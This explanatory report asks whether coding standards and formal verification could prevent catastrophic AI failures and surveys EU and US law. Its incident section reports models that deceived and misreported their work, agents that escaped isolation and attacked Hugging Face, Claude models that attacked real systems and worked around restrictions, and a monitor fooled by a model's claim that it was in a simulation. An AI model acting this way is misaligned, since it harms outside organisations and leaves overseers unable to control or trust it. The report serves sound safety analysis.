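# Strict regulation of how AI software is written: can engineering standards and formal verification prevent catastrophic failures?

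## What would it mean to regulate how AI software is written?

Software regulation sets binding rules for how people design, write and check computer programs. Aviation authorities apply such rules to the software that flies aircraft, and railway authorities apply them to signalling. One AI safety proposal would extend this kind of regulation to AI, and its strictest versions would require a mathematical proof that the code is correct. The main aim is to prevent catastrophic failures, meaning those that cause mass death or comparable irreversible harm.

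### What a rule could cover

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Programmers don't choose the weights. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output scores well on a large set of example data. Other software loads the finished weights onto computers, passes users' requests to the model and limits which files, networks and programs the model can use. Models also write code, which is used in banks, web shops and the AI companies' own systems. A rule could therefore apply to the code that trains a model, the code that runs and confines it, the weights, or the code that a model writes for other uses. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* divides the field in a similar way, into data, infrastructure and applications, and discusses the model itself throughout.

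A programming standard can cover all of this except the weights. Training code and confinement code are ordinary programs, which an engineer can read, test and in principle prove correct. The same is true of code that an AI wrote, since tests and proofs don't depend on who wrote the code. But the weights contain no lines that a reviewer could check against a requirement. Even a training program with no mistakes can produce dangerous weights, because the weights also depend on the data and the scoring.

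Aviation already faces this problem. Its software standards expect engineers to trace code back to written requirements, but machine learning produces functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements" (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, 2025). SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), a joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, has worked on the problem since 2019. In August 2025 it aimed to publish a separate machine-learning standard, ED-324, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists ED-324 as under development.

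Rules can at least govern how people handle weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the agency's general advice on secure programming to AI models. The additions include tasks for protecting training data and model weights, according to a summary in AI Era's *NIST SP 800-218A*. These tasks guard against theft and tampering, but not against dangerous behaviour from a model whose weights are exactly as training set them.

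### Defects, failures and specifications

A defect, or bug, is a mistake in a program or its design that can make the program behave wrongly. A failure happens when a running system does something it should not. A program can have a defect for years without failing if nobody gives it the input that triggers the mistake.

Official usage is looser. The joint vocabulary that three standards bodies publish for software engineers (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) allows "defect" to mean either the cause or the effect. It also defines a failure partly by reference to the specification, the exact statement of what a program must and must not do. That seems too narrow for AI. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has failed, even if its code has no defect and it breaks no specification because nobody wrote one that covers the case.

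The specification also separates verification from validation, which are easily confused. Verification checks whether engineers built the system as specified, while validation checks whether they specified the right thing. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building "the product right" versus building "the right product", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that a system can pass verification and still be unsuitable for its users.

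*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of some thirty systems in real use, reports that the software industry mostly uses "verification" to mean testing, while researchers use it to mean mathematical proof. A statute that required "verification" without defining it would probably let a company comply by testing alone. The narrower term "formal verification" means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every permitted input.

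### A mistake in one line of arithmetic

Binary search is a standard way to find a number in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the number, and repeats. It keeps two positions, low and high, that mark the ends of the part left to search. It computes the middle as (low + high) / 2.

Many programs store such positions as 32-bit integers, which can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, their sum is 3,100,000,000, which is too large. On typical machines it wraps around to 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296. Halving that gives −597,483,648 instead of the correct midpoint, 1,550,000,000. No list has a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error. A C program may keep running and read whatever is at that address, because C lacks memory safety, the guarantee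 that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

Experts published this line for decades. Jon Bentley proved and tested a binary search containing it before printing it in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986). *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recalls Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon, where he had the new doctoral students write a binary search and then dissected one of their faulty attempts in front of the class. Bloch later wrote the version in Java's standard library and made the same mistake as his teacher. The mistake remained there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The overflow occurs only when a list has about a billion entries or more, which was inconceivable in the 1980s and common at Google by 2006.

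Bloch's first repair for the C language was wrong too. He corrected it in 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that it relied on a result that the C standard leaves undefined. Academia Sinica's *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions a dispute among programmers over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. The answer depends on the specification, because the line has no defect if the specification limits lists to a million entries.

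### What each method of checking can show

Engineers check code with methods of varying strength, most of which miss the error in the midpoint line. The weakest is review, in which a second programmer reads the code. A reviewer can notice any kind of mistake, including a specification that describes the wrong behavior, but approval doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. Bentley's book describes the line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down, and a reviewer who compares the code with that description will approve it.

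Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Tests can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. Ordinary tests of binary search use lists of ten or ten thousand entries, and the line always gives the right result on those. Testing every possible input is impractical even for this single line, because there are about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs with low no greater than high, and checking them at a billion pairs a second would take 73 years.

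Fuzzing tests a program with very many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Whether it finds this bug depends on which code the engineer tests. About half of all valid pairs of low and high overflow, so testing the midpoint calculation alone with random pairs would produce a wrong answer almost at once. But in Java the wrong answer doesn't cause a crash at that point, so the fuzzer would miss it unless someone had added a check that the result lies between low and high. The whole search does crash, but only on a list of a billion entries, and fuzzers normally generate small inputs.

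With type checking, the guarantees begin to cover every possible run of the program. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, checks that each operation receives the right kind of value, which prevents errors such as adding a number to a name. The midpoint line takes two integers and produces an integer, so Java's type checker accepts it.

Static analysis also checks a program's text for particular kinds of fault without running it. One common technique, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with rough descriptions such as ranges. If low and high can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,647, their sum can reach 4,294,967,294, and the tool correctly warns of an overflow. The standard repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2. A tool that tracks only ranges will also warn about this version, because it adds the largest possible low to half the largest possible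 difference and gets 3,221,225,470. This second warning is false because low never exceeds high, so the two extremes cannot occur together, but the tool has to track that relationship to rule them out. Engineers who want an analysis that misses no fault of a given kind usually have to accept some false alarms.

Model checking searches every state that a simplified model of the program can enter for one that breaks a stated property. Suppose an engineer shrinks the integers to 8 bits, so that none can exceed 127. Only 8,256 valid pairs remain, and the search soon finds that 100 and 100 have a "midpoint" of −28. If the engineer instead keeps full-sized integers and shrinks the list to ten entries, the search finds nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues explain that if the model preserves every relevant fault of the original, a search that finds no fault proves that the original has none of those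 faults, but a fault found in the model may come from the simplification.

Machine-checked proof is at the top of the ladder. A person or program writes a proof in formal logic, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The proof covers all permitted inputs. The proof for the midpoint takes one line. If low ≤ high, then 2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high, and halving each term shows that the midpoint lies between low and high.

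That proof is valid, but the program is still wrong, because the proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The same thing happens with professional tools. In Viper Project's *Binary Search*, a tutorial for a program verifier called Gobra, the tool proves the entire search correct with (low + high) / 2 in place, because it ignores overflow by default. Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* shows that with overflow checking switched on, Gobra rejects the line for very large lists and accepts the repaired one. Marché and Filliâtre met the same problem in C in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, where the proof step about overflow "cannot be proved". Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, checked the calculation over exact 32-bit integers. His tool proved the corrected version and found a counterexample to the original, in which low and high are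 both 2,147,483,647 and the midpoint is −1. The repair works because low + (high − low) / 2 can never exceed high.

A proof's trusted base is everything that is assumed without proof. For the faulty proofs, it included the proving software and the assumption that integers have no size limit. In September 2010, a user of Frama-C, a toolkit for checking C programs, reported that the faulty midpoint no longer passed after an update to one of the toolkit's provers. Virgile (2010) explained to a puzzled reader of the mailing list that this was good news, because the older version had let a wrong program through.

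Careful projects publish what their proofs assume. seL4 is a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers proved its C code correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts they take on trust: about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. Their proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. Within those limits, the proof rules out arithmetic overflow, and, according to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, a correctly configured system can run untrusted code that cannot interfere with the trusted code beside it. Software that confines an AI model has to do the same job, so it is a more natural target for proof than most AI software.

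The specification is also part of the trusted base. Verification only checks a program against its specification, so someone must validate that the specification describes the intended behavior. The first specification in the Gobra tutorial requires only that any position a search function returns hold the number. In the list 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, a program that returned the position of the second 1 would satisfy it, even though the function is documented as returning the earliest match. The tutorial later strengthens the specification, but a person had to notice the gap.

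A law that demanded proof of correctness would also keep some correct programs off the market until someone found a proof or rewrote the code. No tool can prove or disprove the correctness of every program, and Huang and colleagues stress that a failed proof attempt does not show that a program is wrong.

### Kinds of rule

A regulator can use these methods to set rules for how developers work, set rules for the finished program, or license people. A process rule might require a second engineer to review every change, while a product rule might require that the program never write outside its own memory. Proof-carrying code, which arrives with a proof that the receiving machine checks before running it, would be a strict way to enforce a product rule. US states license the professional engineers who approve plans for bridges, and a state could require a licensed programmer to approve the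 code that confines an AI model.

A goal-based rule sets the required safety result and leaves the developer to show, with argument and evidence, that the system achieves it. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), a paper by British aviation regulators and safety consultants, uses the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule would require that people be kept from falling off. The paper makes three objections to prescriptive rules. If a company does everything the rules require and an accident still happens, the blame falls on whoever wrote them. Rules based on past experience can be useless or even dangerous in an industry that innovates. Prescriptive rules also lock in the best practice of the year they were written, which would matter a great deal in AI.

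One example is the draft of SW01, a British rule for the software of ground-based air traffic services. The draft required developers to reduce risks to a tolerable level and as far as reasonably practicable, and to support this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers had to show that the safety requirements were the right ones (validation), that the software met them (verification), that its other functions did not harm safety, and that all the evidence came from a known version of the software. The last condition would be demanding for an AI company that retrains its model every few weeks, because evidence about the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

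The drawback of this freedom is that the regulator has to judge the argument. SW01 partly addressed this by calling for more rigorous evidence where the risk was greater, a version of what safety standards call assurance levels. For the most critical functions, it called for a second, independent argument. The reason, according to Penny and colleagues, is that testing is convincing only for claims of up to about 100,000 hours (roughly eleven years) between failures. A claim that a disaster will not happen in a thousand years therefore needs some other kind of evidence.

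The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that purely goals-based or purely rules-based regulation is rare, and that regulators often attach guidelines or "safe harbours" to a goal, so that a company that follows a listed practice counts as compliant. A similar mixture seems plausible for AI code, such as a fixed rule against memory errors and a safety case for the whole system. The safety case would have to cover the weights, and most of the ladder is of little use there. Testers can question a trained model, and researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, but nobody has a full specification of good behaviour to prove a chatbot against.

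## Which failures of AI systems come from defects in code?

Strict coding rules can prevent a catastrophe only if a mistake in code would have caused it. No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, so the evidence must come from smaller failures that developers have publicly explained. Plain programming mistakes caused some of these. In the most serious recent ones, a fault in the software around a model gave it unintended access, which the model then used to do harm. All of these failures involved code that trains, runs or confines a model.

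### A reward with the wrong sign

The clearest example of a code defect comes from an early OpenAI experiment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. People picked the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices as a score r, and the training program adjusted the language model to earn high scores. A model trained on the score alone drifts into nonsense such as "easily easily easily", so the program also subtracted a penalty for moving away from ordinary English. It maximised r − β × KL, where KL measures how far the model has moved from its original version and β sets the weight of the penalty.

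Then someone reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone usually produces gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while being trained towards the lowest scores. According to the paper, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). The bug in effect changed this to e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 1 and two continuations start out equally likely, with scores of 2 and −2. Correct training would make the higher-scoring one e^4, or about 55, times as likely as the other, while the faulty program pushed towards making the lower-scoring one 55 times as likely.

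"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that raters would score lowest. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, would have let any rater stop the training.

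Type checking would have missed this bug because a negative number is still a number, and fuzzing would have missed it because nothing crashed. A short test would have caught it by giving the program two texts with equal penalties and checking that the one with the higher score earns the higher reward. An engineer could even prove that this holds for every input, since the specification fits in one sentence.

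### Bugs in the code that runs a model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three overlapping bugs.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine rebalancing of traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users much more than others. A check on each server to reject the wrong kind of request would probably have exposed the bug on its first day.

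The second was a faulty setting that occasionally made Claude produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third defect is the most awkward for advocates of proof. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate routine to find those words on Google's chips, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. A proof about Anthropic's source code would have missed the bug if it assumed that the compiler was correct. Comparing the fast routine with an exact one on many random batches would have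 had a better chance of catching it, although the bug came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic found the bugs because users complained. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This recovery limits the harm a defect does, but it also makes the defect harder to detect in testing.

### Grok's outdated instructions

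On July 7, 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed not the language model itself but an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the text a company puts in front of every conversation. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* says the instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

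The posts were public, so the failure was obvious long before anyone knew its cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI later traced the failure to the update, removed the old code and restructured the system. An automatic comparison of the live prompt with the last approved version would have caught the change. Formal proof would have added little, because the instructions were in English and no specification defined how Grok should behave when given them.

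xAI's explanation seems incomplete, though. The quoted instructions never mention Hitler, and a model with different training might have followed them without praising Nazis. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a learned habit. A company also has some reason to prefer the word "bug", since it can fix a bug in an afternoon.

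### Training code that read the model's reasoning

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a defect that bears more directly on safety. Its risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview says that a technical error exposed the model's chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the practice tasks on which training scores a model. The chain of thought is the reasoning that current models write out before they act, and developers scan it for signs of bad intent. Anthropic tries to keep it away from reward code because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave the incriminating parts out. The company thinks it plausible, but isn't sure, that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

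The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that someone who read 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have noticed the error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

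Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. This tests whether one piece of information can influence another part of the system. Formal methods can sometimes settle that for every input, as in the seL4 developers' proof that secrets do not leak. The defect is therefore a good target for strict rules, although Redwood thinks a process taking a couple of person-weeks would have caught it fairly reliably without any proof. One of the critique's authors guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude's written reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models.

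### A model that failed its tests with no reported bug

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company saw high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than before but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not always disclose its actions accurately.

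None of these reports mentions a defect in code. OpenAI found the problem by testing the trained model. (Whether anyone can prove useful facts about the weights is a separate question.)

Bad code could still be responsible in one way, because the practice tasks used in training are programs too. If the program that grades a task accepts a cheat as a success, training will reward cheating. According to Anthropic's risk update, a check of these tasks before training caught numerous faults but not all of them. Mythos Preview later took some actions that worried the company during early internal use, and Anthropic believes that errors in building the tasks may have contributed. Its main explanation, however, is that training covered too few situations of that kind and that the model carried over habits from training in unintended ways.

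A grading program can match its written requirements and still reward the wrong thing, much as software on the Boeing 737 MAX followed unsafe requirements. Someone would find the mistake only through validation or by examining the resulting model.

### Faulty isolation and bad conduct together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The incident also affected parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

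The agents could reach each other and outside systems, which suggests a fault in their isolation, but joining an attack was a failure in their behavior. OpenAI addressed both problems. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and it also strengthened its alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended.

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises from an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In an assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation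 and concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuit of the task.

Some of the evidence for this came from replaying the incidents with changes. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5, which had behaved worst, that it was not in a simulation, it became more likely to mention possible real-world harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

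Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is good evidence for strict rules on confinement. The required property is simple enough to test by automatically trying to reach an outside address before each exercise. But a proof of the confinement program might not have helped, because a correct program can still have the wrong settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent evaluations in the company's own test environments (sandboxes) found no model that broke through the boundary to outside resources. The review did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none of these compromised an outside system.

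Another Anthropic report from October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Why early writers worried more about code

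Before large trained networks came to dominate the field in the 2010s, people who wrote about AI risk often pictured a mind that programmers would write by hand, with its goals stated somewhere in the source code. Some early proposals for regulation were based on the same picture. If that picture were accurate, a mistake in the lines that define the goals could be fatal. The machine would pursue the wrong goal exactly as written, and if it could edit its own code, it would have a reason to protect the mistake, because correcting it would interfere with that goal. Proving those lines correct would be an obvious precaution.

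OpenAI's 2019 sign error is the closest real case to the fear that a coding mistake could give an AI harmful goals, and it took two flipped signs to produce such a bad result. No single line of code contains a trained model's goals. Redwood notes that training can compensate for many bugs in its own code, so they are hard to notice but can still do harm. A model can also become deceptive or reckless when no one has reported a programming mistake.

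Code errors may matter more in future, though for a different reason from the one early writers had in mind. Redwood argues that mistakes like the exposed chains of thought are mostly embarrassing now but could be fatal with more powerful models, especially as AI does more of the development work and people check less of it. Such a defect could weaken the monitoring that would have revealed a model's bad goals, even if it didn't cause those goals. A later test of one of Anthropic's monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript shows what this might look like, although no bug was involved. The monitor raised no alarm because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

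### The cases by cause

| Main cause | Case | Check likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Code defect | OpenAI's flipped reward, 2019 | Test that higher scores earn more reward |
| Code defect | Claude requests on the wrong servers, 2025 | Check on each server |
| Faulty setting | Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | Test for unexpected characters |
| Compiler defect | Wrong choice of likeliest words, 2025 | Comparison with an exact routine |
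| Code defect | Reward code that saw chains of thought, disclosed 2026 | Audit of what the reward code receives |
| Outdated instructions, probably with learned behaviour | Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | Comparison with the approved prompt |
| Faulty isolation and learned behaviour | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Isolation tests and tests of conduct |
| Faulty isolation and learned behaviour | Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, 2026 | Connection test before each exercise |
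| Mostly learned behaviour, with live internet access | Claude's actions on real websites, 2026 | Tests of conduct and tighter permissions |
| Learned behaviour, as far as is known | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Tests of conduct, which did catch it |

In five of the ten rows, the listed cause is code or settings alone, but this doesn't show that half of all AI failures come from code. Companies choose which failures to publish, and they can only publish those they find. Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents. The choice of what counts as one failure is also arbitrary. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one failure or as 700, and the three Claude bugs of 2025 would share a single row if everything in Anthropic's postmortem counted as one failure.

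Even perfect records would not make it possible to divide failures into separate shares by cause, because some failures have more than one necessary cause. Proper isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, and so would models that stopped when the evidence suggested a real target. Poor isolation and the models' failure to stop were both necessary every time, so 100% of the incidents could be attributed to either one.

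The biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about catastrophes from the table is that none of its incidents came close to mass death. Most of the pure code defects produced bad text, while the break-ins involved both faulty isolation and bad conduct. The mix of causes behind a catastrophe could be quite different.

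## What does the law already require of people who write AI software?

As of December 2026, no general AI law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to follow a coding standard or prove their code correct. These laws mostly require companies to assess risks, test finished systems and document what they did. The most detailed rules about code are in product-safety laws and the older regulations for aircraft and medical devices, but these rarely apply to the training programs and test environments where the failures described above occurred.

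### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires these companies to manage a system's risks throughout its life and test it before sale against thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including defences against people who tamper with the training data. Article 17 is the closest to a rule about code, because it requires written procedures for design, verification and quality control. But the company decides what those procedures contain, so it could require a machine-checked proof of every component or only a few tests before each release. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance.

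The European Commission expected technical standards to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company that follows one meets the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

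The missing standards then delayed the law. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before the duties began. The supplier of the hiring program therefore has another year before any of these articles applies to it.

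The EU AI Act's duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Every supplier must document its model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The supplier of such a model must also evaluate it, try to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these duties covers how to write or check code.

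The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. Its security measures include a review, by a security team or automated tools, of any software interface that can reach unreleased weights. This is a rule about checking code, but a narrow one meant to stop theft and leaks. Following the code of practice doesn't bring the legal presumption that following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

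Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models. Article 92 also lets it request access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation. An official could therefore read a frontier developer's code, but the law sets no standard for judging whether the code is good.

### European product law

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation of 2024, has more rules about code. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must design products for security, keep a list of the software components they use, test security regularly and ship nothing with a known exploitable vulnerability. They have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026, and the other duties start on December 11, 2027.

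The word "known" makes the last of those product requirements much weaker than it sounds. Java's library would have complied for the nine years its midpoint bug went unnoticed. The Act also doesn't require a memory-safe programming language or formal proof, although a manufacturer could use either as evidence of secure design.

It also applies only to products on the market. It covers a chatbot's phone app and probably the servers the app needs to work, but not a program that a company uses only to train its own models. The AI Act has a similar gap, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on sale. The Act's systemic-risk duties narrow this gap, since they cover risks that stem from a model's development. Even so, neither law contains a rule that would have required OpenAI to test the sign of its reward, or Anthropic to check that an exercise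 was offline.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a chatbot could be defective even if every line of its code is correct.

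The directive makes it easier to win compensation from a manufacturer that broke other safety rules, though it sets no requirements for code itself. If a claimant shows that a product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, a manufacturer that skipped the required security tests could face this presumption. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

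### Secure-coding guidance in the United States

The most detailed official text on writing software is a voluntary American one, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022). It recommends that developers follow secure coding practices, examine their source code, test the running program and fix the causes of vulnerabilities. Developers choose the methods, including whether people or automated tools examine the code. SP 800-218A, the profile for AI models described earlier, applies this advice to training and evaluating models but doesn't cover deploying or operating them.

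For a few years the general framework had some legal force. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed the framework's practices. The office withdrew that instruction in January 2026, and each agency now decides whether to ask for an attestation. The AI profile never had comparable backing. NIST wrote it under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A company now has to follow either text only if a contract or another rule requires it.

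### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about risk or a failure to follow the published framework.

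SB 53 contains no rules for writing or checking code, but it can make a company's own rules enforceable. If a developer's framework promises that a second engineer will review every change to the confinement software, the state can penalise the developer for skipping the reviews. Without that promise, the law doesn't require the reviews. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but most categories of incident involve death or injury, so a company may not have to report a confinement bug that hurt nobody.

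New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't regulate code either. The state amended it to resemble California's law, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The two laws may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026 would create federal AI rules and temporarily override some state ones. Lathrop GPM, another law firm, reports that President Trump had already issued an executive order in December 2025 on overriding state AI laws.

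### Federal orders and promises

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 concerns what a nearly finished AI model can do and sets no rule for how developers write code. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

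The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding vulnerabilities in software of all kinds and distributing fixes. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse could reduce defects in existing software, including software that AI companies use, without changing how anyone writes new software.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 addresses the failures in the previous section more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor a model during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports.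 The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems, as models at OpenAI and Anthropic had done. Meta had disclosed a similar incident during testing.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If the companies defined "unexpected", that aim could become a specification for confinement software, and they could test or even prove parts of it. But the standards are internal, so each company can define the word for itself.

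Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may be an auditor or what makes one independent, so a firm could end up judging controls that it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and its text acknowledges that the government may eventually turn the measures into law.

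### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

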